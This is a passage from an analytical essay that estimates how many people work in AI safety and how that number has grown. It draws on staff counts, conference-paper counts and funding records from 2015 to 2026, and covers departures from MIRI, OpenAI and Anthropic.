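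MIRI survived by changing its purpose, deciding in 2023 to put policy and public communication ahead of research. It confirmed these priorities in its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, while the release of ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers more willing to listen. They wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

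By December 2025, MIRI had a communications team of about seven and a separate governance team, and supported only a small amount of its own alignment research, according to its fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025). It was looking for people with policy experience and writers who could explain difficult technical ideas, whereas in 2012 it had wanted mathematicians who could win Olympiad medals.

In a note to Bourgon's post, a member of MIRI objected to the change. They thought MIRI was better suited to research and should hire more people to do experiments, since scientific advisers and regulators needed solid technical evidence more than philosophical argument. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. It seems unlikely to have discouraged many, given how many people now apply for fellowships, but it could still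 have discouraged the few people able to do MIRI's kind of mathematics.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI divided the team's work among other research teams. Leike complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that OpenAI had not given enough computing power to the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

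If Leike was right, OpenAI had the experts but did not give them enough computing power. A new recruit adds little to such a team, because everyone has to share the same computers. Leike had an interest in asking for more, but he gave up a senior post at a leading company after failing to get it, which makes his account more credible.

People disagree about whether disbanding a separate safety team reduces safety work. Google and Meta had also dispersed such teams and, like OpenAI, argued that safety belongs throughout a company. Critics told Axios that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions.

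Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance research in April 2024, estimated that about 16 of some 30 people working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained that August. OpenAI uses this term for systems that can do most economically valuable work. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that people had been "individually giving up". His estimate leaves out staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. It implies that about 14 people left, but the field lost fewer, because Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left in August, both went to Anthropic to work on alignment.

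OpenAI dissolved another small group in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven members moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. This was much less technical than the Superalignment team's task, and all seven people stayed at the company.

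### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that "the world is in peril". He gave no specific reason but wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to write and study poetry, so he left the field, at least for a while. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week because of its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT could manipulate people, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

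Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention, but he was not a safety researcher, so it did not change the number of safety experts. He had trained new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of the warning but stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, as Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports.

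News coverage is a poor guide to how many experts leave the industry. Alberto points out in *The Singularity Paradox* that journalists mostly follow people who move from one AI company to another. For instance, Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risks, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, which did not change the total number of experts in the industry. People who leave the industry get less coverage.

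Some people who leave may also be unable to say why. In October 2026 *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, says that a company may let leavers keep shares they have already earned only if they promise not to disparage it. The public complaints therefore come from people who never signed such a promise or who accepted the cost of speaking. The eight gave different reasons for leaving, including military work and a belief that research on unemployment would be better done outside a company. Some former employees have stayed in the field by turning to independent auditing of AI companies.

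### Where experts should work

The companies can offer researchers things almost nobody else has. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier acknowledge that company researchers use models months ahead of any the public can see. They cite OpenAI's self-reported figure that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day its median researcher works, though a day of an agent's work may be worth less than a day of a person's. Still, someone who wants to find faults in the newest models before their release has a strong reason to work at the companies.

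Chandar and Frazier chose to stay at their universities because they fear that knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower". They have watched colleagues leave for AI companies, and they argue that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. An expert employed by a company may do excellent safety work, but cannot independently check that company or advise a government about it without a conflict of interest.

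Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the same shift in safety research, which companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do instead of universities. Professors in other parts of AI are leaving universities too. By July 2026, the leading companies had hired several that year, including Sanmi Koyejo from Stanford and Bo Li from the University of Illinois, who both joined Meta. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes the moves mainly to the expensive computing power that research now needs and few universities can provide.

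When a professor leaves a university for a company, the field may also lose the students that professor would have trained. A professor who supervised one new doctoral graduate a year for another 20 years would train 20 researchers, although other professors or the company may train some of them instead. This loss matters more in a field short of mentors than in one short of junior researchers.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, wants safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. In an open letter to researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He concedes that employees have access to information and resources that outsiders lack. In 2025 he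 founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says it needs more people.

His advice would work best if the companies could not easily replace those who left, or if they took the departures as a reason to slow down. Otherwise, more willing employees would replace the most cautious ones, and the companies would build the same systems with fewer people inside to object. However, according to 不懂经, several people interviewed by *New York Magazine* said that managers had listened to their concerns and promised changes but then done nothing. Employees whom managers ignore lose little influence by leaving. Nobody has measured how often safety staff change a company's decisions, so both sides rely mostly on personal experience.

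Experts could also move in and out of AI companies. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says professors would ideally learn from industry and then return to teach what they have learned. But he expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, because it would be hard to give up the companies' equipment and go back to students who have very little. Kokotajlo left OpenAI, and told Goldman that he had learned useful things there and did not regret joining, but wished he had left earlier.

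## Counts of researchers and of papers

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that the whole field had about 300 people doing technical AI safety research and about 100 doing other safety work. In September 2025, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he raised those figures to about 600 and 500. He counts full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one.

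McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations that work on AI safety. He estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, making what he calls an "intuitive guess". His guesses for technical organisations add up to 629. He subtracted 25 for three groups he treats as closed, including FHI and MIRI's technical side, which left 604. He used the same method to estimate 500 staff in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. His largest entries are Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical and 25 governance staff, and the European AI Office, with 50.

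If a number rises from A to B in three years, its average yearly growth is (B ÷ A)^(1/3) − 1. McAleese's two estimates therefore imply these rates:

| Workers (FTE) | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | 1.3 years |
| All | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | 2.1 years |

McAleese also fitted a curve to estimates for every year from 2010 to 2025. It gives a lower growth rate for technical staff, 21 per cent a year. At that rate, their number doubles in about 3.6 years.

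McAleese's curve is probably too flat, because he assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. For example, he lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind and counts all of them in 2010, the year it was founded. The other 20 people in his 2010 total of 50 are at MIRI and FHI. Growth from 50 people to 604 in 15 years averages 18 per cent a year, but if DeepMind's 30 are left out of the 2010 total, the average is 26 per cent. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

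### New organisations and longer lists

A second count can be higher because the field has grown or because the person counting has found more of it. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical workers for 2025, and he first reported 620. Part of the excess came from listing Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research events, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. He acknowledged the mistake when a reader asked about it, and Apart now has a single entry of 30. The corrected total of 604 is still about a quarter higher than the prediction.

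He had also made his list longer. In 2022 he listed 20 technical organisations, but his 2025 list has 39 entries that already existed in 2022. Comparing these numbers exaggerates the change somewhat, because in 2022 he also added about 80 people from outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and academics, which he didn't do in 2025.

Organisations that opened after 2022 are a better test of growth, since he cannot have overlooked them the first time. By his estimates they employ 243 technical workers and about 190 others. Suppose that all the older organisations had stayed the same size, apart from the three that he treats as closed:

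technical: 300 − 25 + 243 = 518, or 20% growth a year

non-technical: 100 + 190 = 290, or 43% growth a year

all: 518 + 290 = 808, or 26% growth a year

If his guesses about staff are roughly right, new organisations alone account for growth of about 26 per cent a year. A little of this growth is people changing employer, since METR, with 31 staff, grew out of an older nonprofit. The remaining 300 or so people come partly from growth at older organisations and partly from a longer, less strict list. His published figures are not detailed enough to separate the two, so the 40 per cent in the table is best treated as an upper estimate for the organisations he follows.

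The list became looser, particularly for non-technical work. In 2022 readers told McAleese that few people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence worked on AI safety, and he cut his estimate for the centre to four. In 2025 he estimated 25. A member of the centre then suggested that a quarter of that, about six, would be closer, and McAleese said he could lower his estimate. By that figure, nearly all the apparent growth at the centre came from counting differently. The same may be true of other broad policy institutes on the list.

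McAleese also found that the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 by 2025. This suggests that AI governance grew, but anyone can add the label in a few seconds, and many more people had a reason to after ChatGPT came out.

### People missing from the list

Loose counting inflates McAleese's total, but he also misses people. He accepted a critic's point that he was really counting the staff of safety organisations. For example, he said he would not count at all a language-model researcher who spends part of the week on ordinary performance tests and part on new alignment methods. His technical list also includes only one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's 10-person group at Peking University.

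Another reader tried to estimate the size of the gap from McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people had done technical safety work in 2016, but by 2025 he thought there had been more than 100. He may keep finding people he had missed. If so, the reader calculated, the true current number is probably 50 to 100 per cent higher than his estimate, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical workers instead of 604.

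McAleese answered that he had added organisations but had also changed his model. In the old version, each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while in the new one it has its full staff from the start. That change raises the figures for early years even if he finds no additional researchers, so the reader's range is probably too high, though the direction is right.

At about the time of McAleese's first estimate, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the estimate by the charity 80,000 Hours from 300 people to 400, about three quarters of them in technical research. The total and the split match McAleese's, but Hilton was much more open about the uncertainty and gave a 90 per cent range of 200 to 1,000. The field's growth by 2025 could therefore be anywhere from almost none, if the true number was 1,000, to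 more than fivefold, if it was 200.

Hilton counted only people working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe. He thought another 800 or so worked in complementary roles. A footnote in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* explains that he also left out people still training for such work. That exclusion matters much more now, because fellowships train thousands of people a year and someone halfway through a fellowship is hard to classify. Counting all fellows as workers would make the field look much larger, even with no increase in permanent jobs.

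Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, used a much quicker method in 2022. He estimated there were about ten technical safety groups with about ten researchers each, or 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017. His total is a third of McAleese's figure for the same year, but it implies growth of 27 per cent a year, close to the rate calculated from new organisations. People who define the field differently can still agree on how fast it is growing, as long as each keeps to one definition.

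There seems to be no newer headcount of the whole field. If the number of technical staff kept growing by 20 to 40 per cent a year, it would have risen from the 604 McAleese counted to between roughly 725 and 845 by September 2026.

### Safety staff at the largest AI companies

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) reports that the leading AI companies would not tell her how many people they employ on safety, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to find out. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The 373 were about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

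McAleese had put Anthropic at 40 six months earlier. He listed 15 technical workers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, plus 10 governance workers at each, and did not include xAI. His total for these companies is 105, compared with Glass.ai's 373. Half a year of hiring cannot explain most of that gap.

The two counts cover different work. McAleese looked at each company's published safety research and tried to count people on teams doing it full-time. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites, news articles and other public sources for anyone doing safety-related work, including keeping AI systems secure and stopping them from sending users into psychosis. It also looked among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and people who earn rewards for reporting faults in a company's software. Someone who protects a company's servers from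 hackers may do valuable safety work but be unable to replace an alignment researcher.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said it had embedded safety in all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. A search of public profiles probably does miss people, since many engineers say little online about their work. But the companies know how many safety staff they have, and they again declined to give a figure. Each also benefits from seeming to have many. Outsiders can't check the objection until the companies publish their numbers and define who counts as safety staff.

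McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI's technical staff is close to Kokotajlo's estimate of about 16 a year earlier. Neither figure includes the people who make ChatGPT safer for today's users, but Glass.ai would count them.

If Glass.ai's figure for the four companies replaced McAleese's, his total for the whole field would rise from about 1,100 to about 1,370. So the field is very small even with a count three or four times higher at those companies.

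Olson considers the companies' investment in safety tiny compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful. The percentage slightly understates that investment, because the 11,000 employees presumably include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Olson also points out that a core team of about a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's work on the structure of proteins, which won its chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. She means this as a criticism of companies that seek attention for small humanitarian projects. It is also a good reason not to judge safety research by headcount, since a dozen well-chosen people with enough computing power can evidently achieve a great deal.

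Safety staff may be growing more slowly than the industry around them. One of McAleese's readers noted that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and guessed that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If safety staff grow by 26 per cent a year and other staff by 35 per cent, the ratio of safety staff to other staff falls by about a fifth in three years. The field can grow quickly and still fall behind if the amount of safety work needed depends on how many AI systems other people are building.

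Readers also disagreed about how large the field should be. One contrasted it with the 690,900 people in "green jobs" in Britain, and another replied that most of those are not research jobs. McAleese preferred to compare it with projects such as the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. He got these figures from ChatGPT, so they are rough. By these figures, the field would still be several times too small, but far less than a thousand times too small.

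### Tens of thousands of papers

The field looks much larger when measured by papers. In *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that analyses research data, estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000. In both periods, yearly output roughly quadrupled over five years, or grew by about 33 per cent a year.

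Safety articles made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research in both editions, because AI research as a whole was also growing quickly. In the newest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author and says these are 21 per cent of the total, so there must be about 56,000 safety articles in all. A similar calculation from ETO's figures for all AI research gives roughly 1.8 to 1.9 million articles, of which safety would be about 3 per cent.

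ETO's counts are so large because it defines safety broadly. It includes any research focused on making AI systems do what people intend, with few harmful side effects, once they are in use. Papers on helping a self-driving car recognise a stop sign in the snow, explaining why a program rejected a loan application, or removing bias from a hiring tool would all qualify. The definition excludes most policy research and most work on privacy.

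There were too many articles to read, so ETO trained a computer model to sort them. Staff first labelled a sample by hand. The team then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and other clues, and kept those that were right at least 74 per cent of the time when they marked an article as relevant. The team used these rules to label many more articles and trained the model on them. ETO warns that the model sometimes includes irrelevant articles and that the counts are estimates.

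The field ETO counts is very different from McAleese's, as its most productive institutions show. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles, 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing, which has 588 and is not on McAleese's list. The ten companies with the most articles include IBM and Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Baidu, in tenth place, has only 76. Anthropic may well do more research on the dangers of advanced AI than Bosch, but ETO cannot count work that a company keeps private.

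### The United States and China

American authors contributed to 11,829 AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024, and Chinese authors to 6,772. China had more articles in AI research as a whole, with 459,932 compared with 261,681 from the United States. Safety articles therefore made up about 4.5 per cent of American AI articles and about 1.5 per cent of Chinese ones.

But Chinese output is rising much faster. It grew by 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, or about 36 per cent a year, while American output grew by 66 per cent, or about 11 per cent a year. India's grew by 1,481 per cent. ETO counts only articles in English, so it leaves out an unknown amount of Chinese work.

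The American share of safety articles has dropped from 40 per cent in ETO's first edition to 30 per cent in its second and 21 per cent in its latest, but much of this drop must come from changes in the data. In the second edition, 30 per cent of 45,000 articles is 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, yet the latest edition has only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The number should have risen, because the latest edition drops an early year and adds a busier recent one. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improved records of where authors work, which may explain part of the difference. Growth within one edition is therefore more reliable than a comparison between editions.

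The Chinese figures are the most useful part of this data for judging whether experts are in short supply. McAleese's technical list has 10 people at a Chinese university, while Chinese institutions produce more than half as many safety articles as American ones. Even if most of those articles concern ordinary reliability, a headcount that starts from organisations known to English-speaking safety researchers is bound to miss many capable people.

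### Narrower counts from conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best work at large yearly conferences, whose reviewers reject most submissions. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten of these conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva defines AI safety much more narrowly than ETO does, as research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems to prevent dangers such as misuse and loss of human control. Silva puts papers on the reliability of ordinary systems in a separate category, and papers on discrimination and privacy in another, called AI ethics.

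By this definition, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences almost tripled in size, but safety's share of accepted papers also rose, from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. The share rose most between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers went from 160 to 580. On average, the number roughly doubled every year, far faster than staff numbers could plausibly have grown.

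Silva checked the sorting by running a sample through a second language model and reading the cases where the two models disagreed. Silva agreed with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. The growth is too large to result from such errors, but part of it may come from a change in what AI researchers study. A specialist who tested image classifiers for weaknesses in 2020 was working on ordinary reliability, but could count as a safety researcher in 2025 for testing a powerful language model, without having learned many new skills.

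Silva wrote the paper mainly to criticise the narrow definition, and adopts it because AI companies use it in their safety policies. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva argues that the field has decided whose harm counts as a catastrophe. The definition determines who counts as an expert. Someone who studies racial bias in medical software is a safety researcher under ETO's definition but an ethics researcher under Silva's, and an employer looking for safety staff might never consider them.

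In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted researchers as well as papers. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for keywords and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords and 609 used both. Their definition of safety is broader than Silva's because it includes the reliability of ordinary systems, but they did not yet have the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences.

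| Count | Kind of research | Years | Safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETO | All English-language articles, very broad definition | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, includes ordinary reliability | 2020–2025, partly incomplete | 2,874, plus 609 shared with ethics |
| Silva | Ten conferences, highly capable systems only | 2020–2025 | 2,182 |

Percentages depend just as much on which papers are used for comparison. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covered only research on generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, and only from leading companies and universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025, papers on safety and reliability made up 20 per cent of the companies' total (255 of 1,272) and 14 per cent of the universities' (438 of 3,140). When several institutions shared a paper, each got credit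 for part of it. Estimates of 3 per cent for all AI research, 6 per cent for papers at major conferences and 20 per cent for leading companies' papers on generative AI can therefore all be correct.

### Why there are more authors than workers

Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only safety papers, about sixteen times McAleese's figure of 604 technical workers. Only 1,233 of those authors had written two or more papers. Most of the others probably worked on safety for a single project, perhaps one chapter of a doctorate or a few weeks helping a colleague.

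The number of researchers is much smaller when counted in full-time equivalents. For example, if each of the 9,634 authors had spent two months in total on safety research, together they would have done about 1,600 years of work. Over six years of conferences, that is equivalent to fewer than 270 full-time researchers. If each had spent six months, the equivalent would be about 800. A count of thousands of authors is therefore consistent with a count of several hundred full-time researchers.

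Many safety workers also write no conference papers. McAleese's 500 non-technical workers include campaigners, civil servants and people who draft standards, and only 28 of Silva's safety papers concern governance or strategy. Some technical work rarely appears at conferences too. METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, which mainly test models, have 100 technical staff between them, a sixth of the technical staff on McAleese's list. Yet Silva found just 11 papers in six years on tests for dangerous abilities, and one on biological risks. Testers may publish their results in reports or share them privately with an AI company or a government, partly because a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a weapon could be dangerous.

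Three other subjects make up 72 per cent of the conference papers in Silva's total: interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings; red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults; and alignment training. University researchers can study all three with models that anyone may download. Alignment training also helps companies sell their products, since customers want a model that follows instructions. More papers on these subjects do little for an employer who needs someone to test whether an unreleased model can help with biological weapons.

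The specialist organisations that McAleese counts are growing, but the number of other researchers who publish on safety is growing much faster and seems to account for most of the growth. At two of the largest machine-learning conferences of 2026, about 8 per cent of accepted papers concerned safety. Of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available, 150 had an identifiable link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2019, with a third conference included, 5 of 9 did. Some links are easy to miss, but missing a few would not change these proportions much.

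Given these outside authors, it is hard to believe that few people are *able* to do competent technical safety research. Thousands have already helped to write a paper that passed review at a demanding conference. Many could run experiments in an established line of research after little training, if someone offered them a job and they wanted it. A publication is much weaker evidence that its authors could lead such research, because a paper may have eight authors and only one of them may have chosen the problem. Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Silva recorded who chose it.

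## Funding records, and whether money brought researchers

Most authors of AI safety papers have no visible link to a safety funder, although funders have spent more than a decade trying to enlarge the field. The sums are now tens of thousands of times the $20,000 that the Singularity Institute hoped to raise in 2004.

Large grants began in January 2015, when Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research, soon after its conference in Puerto Rico. In July the institute announced about $7 million in grants for 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications.

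Open Philanthropy also began funding safety research that year, mostly with money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field in 323 dated events, puts Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016, $43.2 million in 2017 and $81.7 million at their peak in 2021. The 2015 figure is probably the couple's contribution to the Future of Life Institute, which Forbes India's *Change agents* rounds to $1 million. A single grant to OpenAI made up $30 million of the 2017 total, so that year's jump is a poor measure of how much safety research was being done.

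Estimates for the whole field were lower. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects several, including $9 million for 2017 and, for 2019, about $40 million from effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money. Open Philanthropy's $13.2 million exceeds the 2017 estimate for the whole field, even though it excludes the OpenAI grant. This is probably because a funder records a grant in full when awarding it, while the recipient spends it over several years.

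Two smaller funders mattered to people whom Open Philanthropy did not support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn. It gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from Manifund, a platform for small grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the 2025 money at about 86 per cent. The Long-Term Future Fund, which often supported individuals, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025.

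A third source, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lasted less than a year. Between February and August 2022 it gave perhaps $32 million to AI safety, of which *A genealogy of AI safety* traced $18.7 million to specific recipients. FTX collapsed in November, and some recipients had to give money back.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

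Governments have also become large funders. *A genealogy of AI safety* records $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for speculative research, and smaller sums from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation. It concludes that public money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That conclusion is doubtful because the paper leaves out money it could not trace to an individual grant. It finds only about $335 million from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, yet Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. Public and private money are also combined in UK AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research grants whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

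Manifund's estimates for individual funders add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The forecasts change quickly. The mid-2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, but by 1 November Manifund expected $200 million. Both totals exclude most government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

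| Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | $1.19 million | Open Philanthropy, technical safety | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | The same, including $30 million to OpenAI | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Effective altruist spending on AI safety | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Open Philanthropy, technical safety | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
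| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | about $566 million | Sum for the main funders, with some overlap | Manifund |
| 2026 | about $1.85 billion | The same, partly forecast | Manifund |

The rows differ in scope, so they don't form a continuous series. For instance, the 2021 figure covers only technical safety, while the 2024 figure also includes security and field-building. Public records are also incomplete. A reader of Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* warned that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Still, no plausible correction would remove the steep rise after 2024.

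### Did scientists relabel their work?

In 2006 Yudkowsky predicted that $100 million in sudden grants would make a thousand scientists rewrite their proposals, and would produce false solutions instead of expertise. Musk offered $10 million and attracted nearly 300 applications, so a rush of a thousand is plausible. To find out how many of the applications were old projects with new titles, someone would have to compare each one with the same scientist's proposals from a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute published the winners, which is not enough for that comparison.

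Stuart Russell, one of the winners, stayed in the field. But he had already spoken at FHI's conference in 2013, so he was not one of the incurious scientists Yudkowsky had in mind.

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research proposals should be a better test of whether money brings researchers, but Coefficient does not seem to have published how many people applied, how many proposals met its standard or what the applicants had worked on before. The call offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, and more if enough good proposals arrived, according to Longterm Wiki (2026), a machine-compiled reference site. Coefficient evidently thought good proposals might be scarcer than money, since it offered to exceed its budget.

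Universities notice such calls. Ohio State's *Event Recap* describes a briefing where the university's academics heard about funding from Coefficient and from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports many kinds of research. The Schmidt calls included up to $500,000 for using AI to predict how materials behave and up to $1 million for detecting deception in language models. Ohio State staff had already won $500,000 from Schmidt for AI safety research. A briefing like this could prompt relabelling, but scientists with a real interest in AI safety could also learn from it that funding is available.

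Smaller calls have published better figures. In 2026 a new funding database called grantmaking.ai offered $1 million in small grants and received 581 applications. It screened out 143, its reviewers endorsed 91 (about 16 per cent of the total), and it funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed applications were not funded. A fund for research on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, chose eight of more than 100 applicants. These rates depend on both the quality of the proposals and the size of the budget, and a grant of $30,000 attracts different people from a grant of $1 million.

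In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million, but its evaluators recommended $63 million. Part of the increase came from Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a second donor. But Tallinn's share alone was $34.1 million, above the top of the range, which suggests that the evaluators found more worth funding than the organisers had expected.

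Whether the money has bought false solutions depends on who is judging. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* argues that Open Philanthropy relies too much on credentials and pays many academics for work that could not make a superintelligent system safe. This criticism is close to Yudkowsky's fear of 2006. The review recommends hiring some of the very few people who can judge theoretical research on its merits. Someone who does not share MIRI's doubts about experiments with today's models would see the same grants as a success. The review also says that nobody will know who was right until it is too late to change the grants.

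The prediction partly fails, because many researchers entered the field without safety grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 34 papers on the internal workings of AI models in 2020 and 657 in 2025, but only about $1 million in individual grants labelled for that subject. The true total is surely higher, since this figure omits general support for organisations that do such work, but it would have to be many times higher for grants to explain the growth. Papers on training models from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, after AI companies adopted the method for their products. Commercial demand and access to interesting new systems probably drew in more researchers than philanthropy did.

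### Whether grantees stayed

Some grantees stayed in the field and built organisations. In 2019, Coefficient made its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became MATS, which was then a students' side project. The first cohort had five fellows, and each cohort now has about 100. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a grant of $143,000 in August 2023 that started Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million.

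Funders chose to publicise these successes, the second in an appeal for more money. A fair test would follow everyone who received a first grant in a given year, including those who later returned to other work. The collapse of FTX offered an unusually good chance to do this, because many grantees lost funding at once for reasons unrelated to their research. Those who kept working on safety without a replacement grant were presumably sincere, but nobody seems to have traced them.

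OpenAI is the most awkward case for a count of grantees who remained in the field. It would count as a success because it stayed in AI. It has employed many safety researchers, but it also became one of the companies whose systems those researchers worry about. A commenter in a 2026 discussion of grantmaking wrote that the $30 million grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

Funding has also grown much faster than the number of people. Coefficient's commitments doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the field's headcount was growing by perhaps 20 to 40 per cent a year. Part of the difference is timing. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Redwood Research received $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient has since disclosed a further grant of more than $70 million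 over two years. Redwood cannot yet have hired everyone this money will pay for. Grants also pay for computing power and higher salaries. The number of additional researchers produced by 2026 funding will not be clear until at least 2028.

### How the diagnosis changed with the money

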